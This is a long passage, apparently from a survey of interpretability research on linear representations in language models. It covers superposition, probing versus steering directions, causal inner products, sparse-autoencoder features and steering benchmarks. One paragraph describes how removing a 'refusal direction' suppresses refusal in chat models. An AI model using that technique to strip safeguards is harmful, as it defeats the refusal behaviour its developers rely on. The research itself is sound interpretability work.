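The nonlinear result is a classical theorem from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Its decoder returns the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that would produce the observed activation vector. The two linear bounds are new. The lower bound holds when ε is greater than √5 × k^(3/2)/√m, which is a mild condition when there are far more features than are active at once.

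The upper bound comes from choosing random directions whose pairwise dot products all stay below ε/k in magnitude. At most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1, so their combined interference stays below k × ε/k = ε. Keeping all dot products below some μ requires on the order of (log m)/μ² dimensions, and setting μ to ε/k gives (k² log m)/ε². For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some readout vector must respond by more than ε/k in magnitude to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so a text in which k of those same-sign features are fully active, and no others are active, produces a readout error of more than ε.

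With either kind of decoder, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is compatible with linear readability. The decoders differ in how many features can be active together. Doubling that number roughly doubles the dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs and roughly quadruples those a linear one needs. A layer could therefore contain features that a researcher's nonlinear decoder recovers but that no single neuron in the next layer can pick out. Giving the neuron a threshold and a ReLU doesn't remove this difference. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for the easier task of detecting whether yes-or-no features are present, as long as k is below √m.

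These guarantees cover every possible combination of k features, and a network that only has to handle the combinations common in its training data might need fewer dimensions. Garg and colleagues add that a next layer with d₂ neurons has only d₂ linear readouts, so it can't read an exponential number of features one by one even when each of them is accessible. They take this as a sign that layers do more than extract individual features.

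### Features that don't add up to the activation

Garg and colleagues assume that features add up to the activation vector and ask whether each feature can be read out linearly. The reverse inference also fails, since a linear readout for every feature doesn't guarantee that the features sum to the activation vector. Interpretability researchers have debated a hypothetical language model with a thousand animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", all inside a fifty-dimensional part of activation space. Fifty attributes, such as size and furriness, span the same space, and each animal's direction is a mix of them. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants, while others read the attributes, for example to infer that a furry animal may bother someone with allergies. The model uses all 1,050 variables, and linear readouts recover them approximately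 because few animals appear at a time.

A version with two attributes shows the problem. Let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.8, 0.6). When a text mentions a bear, the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1 for bear, 0.8 for size and 0.6 for furriness, all correct. But if we multiply each direction by its value and add the results, we get

1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2),

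which is twice the activation vector. The bear feature alone accounts for the whole vector, and so do the two attributes.

In the full example, a dictionary could list all 1,050 directions and halve every coefficient. The weighted sum of the directions would still equal the activation, but the coefficients would no longer be the values the circuits read. A circuit that simply reads "elephant" would seem to depend half on the elephant entry and half on fifty attributes. If the dictionary listed only animals, the allergy circuit would seem to have a thousand small inputs, and if it listed only attributes, the elephant circuit would seem to have fifty. One suggested remedy is to look for circuits first and then call whatever they read a feature.

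Critics of the example replied that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes, because it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. They concluded that the attributes are the basic units and that a good dictionary should contain only them. The defence was that some circuits still respond to the elephant mix in particular, and a description in terms of attributes hides this, much as a description in terms of neurons would. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a "feature". If having a specific function in the model is enough, as in Smith's usage, both sets qualify, and composition as addition fails for the full list even though every item on it is linearly readable. The example shows that this is possible, but not that language models work this way.

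### Why would training produce linear representations?

Linearity can fail in many ways, so it needs an explanation where it does occur. Elhage and colleagues argued that linear representations are easy for the next layer to read and are what the obvious algorithms for a layer would produce. They thought nonlinear representations would generally be inefficient, but presented this as an intuition.

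*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) derives linearity from the training objective instead. In its simplified model of language, each word corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. As in real language models, the log of the ratio of the probability of "king" to that of "queen" is h · (u_king − u_queen), where h is the final activation vector and u_king and u_queen are the vectors stored for the two words.

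Take contexts that leave gender open, and suppose that the odds of male against female are the same whatever the other concepts are. Then "king" against "queen" has the same odds as "man" against "woman", so for every such context

h · (u_king − u_queen) = h · (u_man − u_woman).

The two difference vectors can then differ only by a component perpendicular to all of those contexts. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent in the training data, which is a strong assumption for real text.

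Jiang and colleagues' other argument doesn't depend on it. When the context shows that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be close to zero, and training keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" apart. Learning each difference vector is then a yes-or-no classification problem. Many vectors would solve it, but gradient descent, the standard training method, is known to converge towards the direction that separates the cases by the widest margin. Since the problem is the same for every male–female pair, all the difference vectors become parallel in the limit. The proof covers a simplified part of next-word prediction, and one version also requires the vectors to start out orthogonal and equally long. In simulations with three to seven concepts, average cosine similarities were at least 0.97. In Meta's LLaMA-2 model, context and word vectors aligned better for matching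 concepts than for mismatched ones, but much less closely than in the simulations.

These arguments cover only the final layer, but the clearest linear structure tends to appear earlier. In one 28-layer model in the survey by Lee and colleagues, probing and steering for traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Effects for sentiment also peak in the middle layers and then decline, while most of the nonlinear representations in the survey came from final layers. Why this happens is an open problem, and the main theory currently can't explain the evidence researchers most often cite for the hypothesis.

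Perfect alignment isn't guaranteed even in very simple networks. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve the training of a two-layer linear network on objects that vary in shape and colour. They track α, the cosine similarity between "red square minus red circle" and "blue square minus blue circle". At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

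Here νₓ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and νᵧ is the same ratio for the training targets. α ends at 0.6 if both ratios are 0.25, and reaches 1 if either is zero. Yang and colleagues note that νᵧ may not be negligible in next-word prediction, because each target is a sample from a range of possible words.

They also prove, for very wide two-layer networks, that a nonlinear function such as ReLU can't improve positive alignment and generally weakens it. To test this in Google's Gemma 4, they replaced the nonlinear function in the last MLP with one that leaves its input unchanged. Alignment rose for all 18 translation concepts, but the accuracy of probes on new cases rose by only about one percentage point on average. Their theory predicts that alignment grows towards the output when the targets are better aligned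 than the inputs, so it doesn't explain a peak in the middle either.

### The role of the training data

Another explanation concerns how often facts appear in a model's pretraining data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies relations such as the one between a country and its capital. Let s be the activation vector for a country at a middle layer and o the final-layer vector for its capital. The relation counts as linear if a single matrix W and vector b give o ≈ Ws + b for every country. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that this works for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both relations.

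Merullo and colleagues found that linearity correlated at 0.82 with how often the two halves of a fact appear together in the training data. In the three models they tested, linear relations formed consistently above roughly 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 co-occurrences. The correlation is evidence about when linear structure appears, but it doesn't establish that frequency causes it. The finding also concerns a looser kind of linearity than a direction, because W can rotate and stretch the whole space. The relation reduces to adding one fixed vector, as in the king and queen example, only when W leaves s unchanged.

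Variety in the data may matter as well as frequency. *Beyond Decodability* reports that image models trained from scratch often let a linear probe recover features without representing images as sums of their parts. The additive structure appeared only when the training data were highly diverse. According to *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, when a model has limited room, next-word training preserves the directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the directions are orthogonal, each direction's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is. The directions this theory favours were also the easiest to read linearly in synthetic tests, small trained transformers and pretrained language models. In the general case, however, the theory identifies only a subspace, and doesn't determine which direction within it belongs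 to which concept.

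## Is the direction that reads a feature the one that writes it?

Even when a feature satisfies addition and scaling, two different vectors could be called its direction. In the contract example with overlapping directions, the direction for French is a = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and the direction for law is c = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Projecting onto a gives the wrong value for French, but taking the dot product with w = (30/65, 66/65, 3/65) gives the right one. The dot product of w with a is 1 and with c is 0, so for the contract's activation vector, (6, 0, 5), the result is (180 + 15)/65 = 3.

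But to raise the French value alone, we have to add a, not w. Since w is roughly 1.25a − 0.55c, adding it to an activation vector raises the French value by about 1.25 and lowers the law value by about 0.55.

### Scores and displacements

A reading direction is a linear functional, which turns an activation vector into a score. A writing direction is a displacement, the difference between two activation vectors. They behave differently when the coordinates change, so they are not interchangeable, even though both are lists of d numbers.

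Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation vector in a two-dimensional layer and halve the weights that read it, so that the network's output stays the same. A displacement of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (1/2, 1) to give the same scores. The two vectors were identical, and now the angle between them is 37 degrees. In general, if every activation vector h becomes Ah for an invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av and a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

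*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probes into displacements is consistent under all such changes, except the trivial one that turns every probe into zero. An inner product, which defines lengths and angles, supplies a rule. The ordinary dot product, for example, pairs each probe with the displacement that has the same coordinates. Rotations preserve this pairing. If we stretch every direction equally, the paired vectors still point the same way, but their lengths no longer match. If we stretch some directions more than others, as in the example, the paired vectors can point in different directions.

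Some parts of a transformer can be stretched unevenly without changing the function the model computes. An attention head compares positions by taking dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, and any invertible change to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys. The angle between two keys therefore isn't determined by that function. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its angles are facts about that model, but they add that anyone making a more general claim must show that the angles are stable across training runs.

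*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that directions that read a feature and directions that write it also transform differently when researchers carry them from one model to another. Suppose a matrix M translates model A's activations into model B's, and a matrix N translates them back. A steering vector v for model A becomes Mv in model B. To use A's probe w on B, we translate B's activation into A's space and then apply w, so the new probe is Nᵀw. Within one model, a sparse autoencoder uses separate directions for the two roles, reading with the rows of its encoder matrix U and writing with the columns of its decoder matrix D.

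Researchers often use one vector both to read a feature and to write it. Yao and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues that adds both probe weights and steering vectors to activations and compares their directions by cosine similarity. The comparison makes sense if the dot product is the right geometry. Adding the probe weights requires more, because their length also matters. Yao and colleagues also cite the "refusal direction", a difference of means that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models. To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues add the vector at its original length. To suppress refusal, they scale it to a unit vector r and replace h with h − (r · h)r, so r both reads the amount to remove and writes the correction.

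### Why the best probe differs from the mean difference

Even in fixed coordinates, the two directions can be far apart for a statistical reason. Let δ be the mean difference for a concept. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how the coordinates vary together among texts that all have the concept or all lack it. (We assume that Σ is the same for both groups.) When we project onto w, the average scores of the two groups differ by w · δ, and the scores within each group have variance wᵀΣw. The Fisher discriminant is the w that makes the gap as large as possible relative to the spread, by maximising

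(w · δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

Σw = [(wᵀΣw) / (w · δ)] δ.

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so Σw must point along δ. The best reading direction is therefore proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. If both groups are normally distributed with covariance Σ, no other score separates them better, even a nonlinear one.

Take two dimensions, with δ = (1, 0), a variance of 1 for each coordinate and a covariance of 0.9 between them. Then

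Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −0.9)/0.19,

which is about 42 degrees away from δ. We can compare the two directions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Projecting onto δ gives a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, for an AUC of about 0.76. Projecting onto (1, −0.9) also gives a gap of 1, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and the AUC rises to about 0.95.

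The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so it is useless by itself. But it shares most of its noise with the first coordinate, so subtracting it cancels that noise.

As a displacement, (1, −0.9) is harder to justify. Adding it lowers the second coordinate by 0.9, although texts with the concept aren't lower there on average. Adding δ moves the centre of one group exactly onto the centre of the other. But δ isn't necessarily the better steering vector, because the effect depends on what later layers read. If the next layer used the weights (1, −0.9), a step of length one in that direction would change its reading by 1.35, compared with 1 for the same step along δ. Which direction steers better is an empirical question. In three language models, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing.

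The two directions coincide when multiplying δ by Σ changes only its length, for example when activations vary equally in every direction within each group. The angle between them also depends on how the researcher fits the probe. Activations have thousands of dimensions, often more than there are labelled examples, and the estimated Σ then has no inverse. Researchers commonly use (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ instead, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. As λ grows, the probe turns towards δ. In the example, λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to (2, −0.9), which is only 24 degrees from δ.

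### From probe weights back to the mean difference

Multiplying the reading direction by the covariance reverses the adjustment:

Σ(1, −0.9) = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0),

which points along δ again. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made this point about brain recordings. They call the reading weights a filter and the way a signal shows up in the measurements a pattern.

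In Haufe and colleagues' simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Someone who treated the weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that the second sensor records it. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon using such a map to decide where to cut. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one.

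For a single probe, they show that the pattern is proportional to Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, with both groups pooled. Each entry of Σₕw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, so converting a trained probe into a pattern needs no labels. If half the texts in the two-dimensional example have the concept, Σₕw is (0.44, 0), so the overall covariance also recovers the direction of δ.

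Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true pattern at between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on how they were regularised. After conversion, the correlations were at least 0.96. Forcing most of the weights to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal present in many sensors.

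The converted vector includes everything that varies with the score. If most of the French texts in a sample are contracts, the pattern for French may also contain law, as the mean difference does. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate brain processes that are active together. A pattern shows how activations differ when the score is high, which may not be the change that French alone would make.

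### Three notions of linear representation

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, require a writing direction to change one concept and leave the others alone. They distinguish three things that researchers mean by a linear representation:

- Subspace: all word pairs for a concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender, differ in the same direction.
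- Measurement: a linear probe gives the probability of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

They work with the final layer's activation vector h and the stored word vectors u. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and English-versus-French do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not separable, because the output can't be French and Russian at once.

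If the subspace notion holds for gender, then u_queen − u_king and the other gender differences are all positive multiples of one vector g. The log odds of "queen" against "king" are h · (u_queen − u_king), which is then a positive multiple of h · g. So g is a probe for gender, and the subspace notion implies the measurement notion.

Intervening on gender requires a different vector, l. Adding l to h changes the log odds for gender in proportion to l · g, and those for a separable concept with vector f in proportion to l · f. To raise the log odds for gender without changing those for any separable concept, l must satisfy l · g > 0, and l · f = 0 for every such f.

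In a vocabulary of four words with the vectors king = (0, 0), queen = (1, 0), roi = (0.6, 0.8) and reine = (1.6, 0.8), the gender direction is g = (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is f = (0.6, 0.8). Adding g to h raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but also raises those of "roi" against "king" by 0.6, which multiplies the odds of French by about 1.8. Adding l = (1, −0.75) instead has the same effect on gender and no effect on language.

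### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues look for an inner product that turns g into l. Training alone doesn't provide one, because replacing every u with Au and every h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh leaves all the model's predictions unchanged. (Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent can still favour the ordinary dot product, with independent concepts almost orthogonal.) Park and colleagues therefore add the requirement that separable concepts be orthogonal, and they call an inner product with this property causal.

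Such an inner product has the form gᵀMf for some matrix M. If gᵀMf is zero for every separable f, then Mg satisfies the conditions for l. So M converts each concept's reading vector into its writing vector, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space. We can also use M to change coordinates so that the two vectors become the same, which is how Park and colleagues unify the three notions.

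To find M, they assume that a word picked at random from the vocabulary has uncorrelated values for two separable concepts. This leaves d numbers undetermined. They make the simplest choice, though they say they have no principle for it, and obtain M = Cov(u)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the word vectors. In the four-word vocabulary, the variances are 0.34 and 0.16 and the covariance is 0.12, so M has the rows (4, −3) and (−3, 8.5). Then Mg = (4, −3), which is 4 times the clean intervention (1, −0.75).

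To get a writing direction from a reading direction, Haufe and colleagues multiply by the covariance of the activations, while Park and colleagues multiply by the inverse covariance of the word vectors that read those activations. The two procedures are compatible because they use covariances of different things, but they aren't guaranteed to produce the same writing direction.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the difference vector of each word pair aligned with the average of the other pairs much better than random differences did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, except within related groups such as verb forms. The direction from French to Spanish also separated French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the gender direction did not.

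For steering, they used contexts where "king" was the most likely next word. Adding Mg raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" and left the log odds of "King" against "king" roughly constant. After "Long live the", a strong enough intervention made "queen" the most likely next word.

### What does near-orthogonality show?

The theory covers only the final layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, whereas researchers usually steer at earlier layers. It also applies only to concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way. Even a suitable pair can be ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank in a deck of cards.

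Their main objection concerns the evidence from orthogonality. Using the causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which pushes them towards orthogonality whatever they stand for. If a model had no more words than dimensions, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal. Real vocabularies are larger, but random vectors in many dimensions are almost orthogonal anyway. In n dimensions, their cosine similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Google's Gemma 2B.

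Golechha and colleagues ran the code from a follow-up paper by Park and others, which applies the same inner product to hierarchies such as animals and mammals. They found that joy was nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also found orthogonality in categories made of random, unrelated objects, and in real categories when they replaced the model's trained word vectors with random numbers.

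This is a strong objection to treating orthogonality as evidence that a model has learned which concepts are separable. It also affects how we should interpret the steering result. If whitening makes almost any two directions orthogonal, steering with Mg will barely change the log odds for most other concepts, including meaningless ones. That is useful, but it tells us little about how the model organises concepts. The groups of related concepts are weak evidence too, because some of those concepts share words. If the vectors for "accept", "accepts" and "accepted" were orthogonal and equally long, the differences "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepted" minus "accept" would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The objection doesn't explain why the differences for separate word pairs line up when the pairs express the same concept, because differences between random vectors wouldn't.

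Scrambling the covariance can test whether it contains useful information about concepts. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used the covariance to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models, then repeated the procedure with a fake covariance matrix that stretched space by the same amounts but along random directions. The real matrix beat a method without whitening 50.3% of the time and the fake one 51.0% of the time, so neither helped. This is evidence against using the inner product to carry directions between languages, but it doesn't show that the inner product fails within one language. In support of the inner product, *When Language Representations Interact* reports that language concepts were largely separable under a covariance-adjusted version, across 28 bilingual contrasts in three models. Given how random vectors behave,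 the strength of such a result depends on how far it exceeds a random baseline.

### Writing directions that depend on the context

Park, Choe and Veitch have since criticised their own measure of a clean intervention in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), written with Nief. They point out that log odds aren't probabilities, so an intervention could leave the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged while both words lose probability to an unrelated word such as "friend". They also describe adding a probe vector to an activation as a "type mismatch", and propose a method called dual steering to avoid it.

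For an activation h, let φ(h) be the average of the word vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives those words. Probe vectors belong to the same space as φ(h), so dual steering adds the probe there and looks for the activation that produces the new average. For a small step, this means moving h in the direction

Cov(u | h)⁻¹w,

where Cov(u | h) is the covariance of the word vectors under the model's current predictions. The causal inner product uses a similar matrix, but gives every word in the vocabulary equal weight. Because the predictions change with the context, a single reading direction can have a different writing direction in each context.

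Park, Nief and colleagues prove that, among activations with a given probe score, dual steering finds one whose predictions diverge least from the originals. They tested it on Gemma 3 4B, using concepts such as changing a verb to its third-person form. For one sentence, adding the probe vector directly moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" at intermediate strengths, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Across the tests, dual steering preserved unrelated predictions better when the two methods were equally successful on the target concept.

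Adding the mean difference of activations involves no type mismatch, and it also often kept the total probability of the relevant word pairs stable, though it could change the ranking of other words. Dual steering depends on the quality of the probe, and its matrix becomes nearly impossible to invert when the model is almost certain of the next word, so the method adds a small constant to the diagonal. Like the causal inner product, dual steering applies to layers that directly determine a set of probabilities. How this geometry shapes the intermediate layers remains an open question.

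## How far apart are probe, steering and dictionary directions in practice?

Reading and writing directions can differ in theory, but how much they differ in trained models has to be measured. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark compared a trained probe with the mean difference, as did Li and colleagues in separate work, and both groups found that the mean difference can steer better. Such comparisons test only two directions at a chosen strength, and they can favour a direction simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore tested a range of directions between a probe and the mean difference, and compared their steering effects at the same level of side effects.

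### From the best probe to the mean difference

Their experiments used three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, and two concepts. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. For each model and concept, they computed the probe (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean difference, for 13 values of λ. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. A larger λ brings the probe closer to δ, so they included δ as the endpoint.

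They measured each direction's AUC on new texts to test how well it detects a concept. They tested steering by adding the direction to the activations and measuring the change in the probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and compared the probabilities of positive and negative words. They also applied every intervention to 200 neutral sentences and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, so that they could compare the directions at strengths that changed these probabilities by the same amount.

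In all six combinations of model and concept, the best directions for reading had λ near τ and an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The best directions for steering had λ between 10τ and 316τ, which put them much closer to the mean difference. Directions at the probe end of the range had cosine similarities of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, or angles of about 63 to 76 degrees.

Projecting onto the mean difference itself detected the concepts less well, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.89. The lowest AUC, for truthfulness in Gemma, was little better than guessing. But a direction that is nearly useless as a probe can still steer a model, since adding that vector shifted Gemma's answers almost as much as the corresponding vector shifted Qwen's.

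Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with fewer directions. Directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. Their criterion allows some overlap between the best directions for reading and for steering, but they overlapped in only four of the 59 cases.

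Where the best steering direction lies is less certain. For truthfulness, no direction steered clearly better than the mean difference, and the direction at τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. However, the sentiment probes used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts used only the first 24. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The direction at τ then had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect. The best direction for reading still differed from the best direction for steering in all six combinations.

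The assumption that only the part of a push along δ changes the model's behaviour explains most of this pattern. Under this assumption, a direction's effect relative to that of δ is its cosine similarity with δ multiplied by how many times harder one can push along it than along δ for the same side effect. For truthfulness in LLaMA, this predicts 38% of δ's effect at τ and 74% at 10τ, while the measured values were 21% and 74%. Across all directions, predictions and measurements correlated at 0.91 or higher in every combination.

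The account is less accurate for Gemma, where the direction at τ had 64% of δ's effect on truthfulness instead of the predicted 33%. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that is useful for neither reading nor steering. A mean difference can therefore steer well even when much of it is irrelevant to the concept.

### Directions carried to another model

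Sadeghi and Becker also translated both kinds of vector from one model to another, using linear maps they fitted on neutral text. A translated probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probe. A translated mean difference had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own mean difference. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases.

This comparison makes the probes look better than they are, because an AUC can't exceed 1. A probe with an AUC near 1 can lose a third of the separation between the two groups and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUC. On a scale with no upper limit, probes kept 65% to 79% and did better in nine cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts poorly, which may explain some of the loss in steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

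The evidence is clearer that probes and displacements need different translation rules. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had 62% of the native vector's effect in LLaMA and 69% in Qwen when it was translated as a displacement. When the same vector was translated as if it were a probe, the effects were −13% and −3%.

### The two vectors of a dictionary feature

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector that reads it (a row of U) and a decoder vector that writes it (a column of D). Training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so neither vector has to match a named concept.

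A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ even in an autoencoder that works perfectly. In the contract example with overlapping directions, the decoder vector for French would be a, but the encoder vector would have to cancel the overlap with law, as w does. The angle between a and w is 26 degrees. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) apply Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns in the same way. They treat the encoder as a detector that may respond to more than the signal of interest, and use the decoder vector as the feature's representation.

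Dictionary features get their labels only after training, so a direction labeled "French" represents French only to the extent that the label is accurate. If steering with it works badly, the direction may have little effect on the model, or the label may be wrong.

### Detection and steering on a benchmark

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared probes, mean differences and dictionary directions on a much larger set of concepts. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concept descriptions per layer taken from the public labels of SAE features. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and each supervised method learned from 144 labelled examples. The detection test included difficult negatives, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

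For the steering test, Wu and colleagues added each vector while the model answered general instructions. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer graded 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. They chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and evaluated it on the other half. The table gives averages over the four layers.

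| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One vector trained for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker on steering but not on detection, where they found the mean difference much worse than the best probe. The choice of concepts may explain the disagreement. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914 on the benchmark, so word counts alone must be enough to detect many of its concepts. Truthfulness is harder to detect from word counts, and correcting for the covariance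 may matter more there.

Wu and colleagues trained one vector for both detection and steering. During training, they added it to the activations in proportion to its own strongest detection scores, and adjusted it to make texts containing the concept more likely. It detected concepts about as well as the probe and steered far better than the mean difference. One vector can therefore do both jobs reasonably well, even if it isn't the best possible vector for either. So the poor steering of ordinary probes isn't evidence that detection and steering need different vectors.

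Dictionary features did poorly at both detection and steering when Wu and colleagues chose them by label. Choosing the feature that best detected each concept in the training examples raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but hardly changed the steering score. Prompting had by far the highest steering score, although it is a demanding baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

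Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were partly to blame, and Jørgensen and Hansen tested this with a different labelling method. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 in the original tests. Prompting still worked better. The method also filtered features by their estimated effect on the model's output, but omitting this step made only a modest difference.

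The reply shows that some dictionary directions can both detect and produce the concept in their label. It doesn't show that a dictionary contains such a direction for every concept a researcher might choose, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags with a good match. Prompting scores rose on these tags too, so the concepts were probably easier. Bad labels could also partly explain Shukla's finding that decomposing steering vectors almost never recovered the dictionary features for the same concept.

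### A label that fits the texts but not the effect

A label can accurately describe the texts that activate a feature and still be a poor description of what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in Qwen3 1.7B they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer". It was most active in texts that began with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, while adding the feature's decoder vector at strengths from −1,000 to 1,000. For comparison, activation vectors at the feature's layer had an average length of about 1,577.

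Without steering, 88% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Adding the vector lowered that rate to 34% at a strength of 500 and to zero at 1,000, but the rate should have stayed high if the label described the feature's effect. At 500, the model spoke like a philosopher and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these answers also repeated their own phrases. Only 12 of 96 passed a check for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

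Subtracting the vector of a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B, at a strength of 200, produced fluent text, and 89% of the answers passed the check. The disclaimer rate fell from 97% to 61%, and the share of answers using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%. Subtracting a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, so only the switch to "we" was unexpected. The Qwen result does contradict the feature's label, but most of the text was damaged.

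Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further convincing case. They don't conclude that such features are rare, because steering strong enough to change Qwen's style usually also damaged its text. Standard automatic checks, which look for loops and very short outputs, missed much of this damage. Their labels also came from a limited set of texts, and a larger set might have revealed the contemplative voice. They cite wider evidence of the same problem from Arad and colleagues, who found that features rarely score highly both for responding to a concept in the input and for affecting the output.

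### Why steering vectors fail on some inputs

Mean differences can also be unreliable as steering directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests them on 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each training example has a question, an answer that shows the behaviour and an answer that doesn't. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two answers over 250 examples. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of new questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

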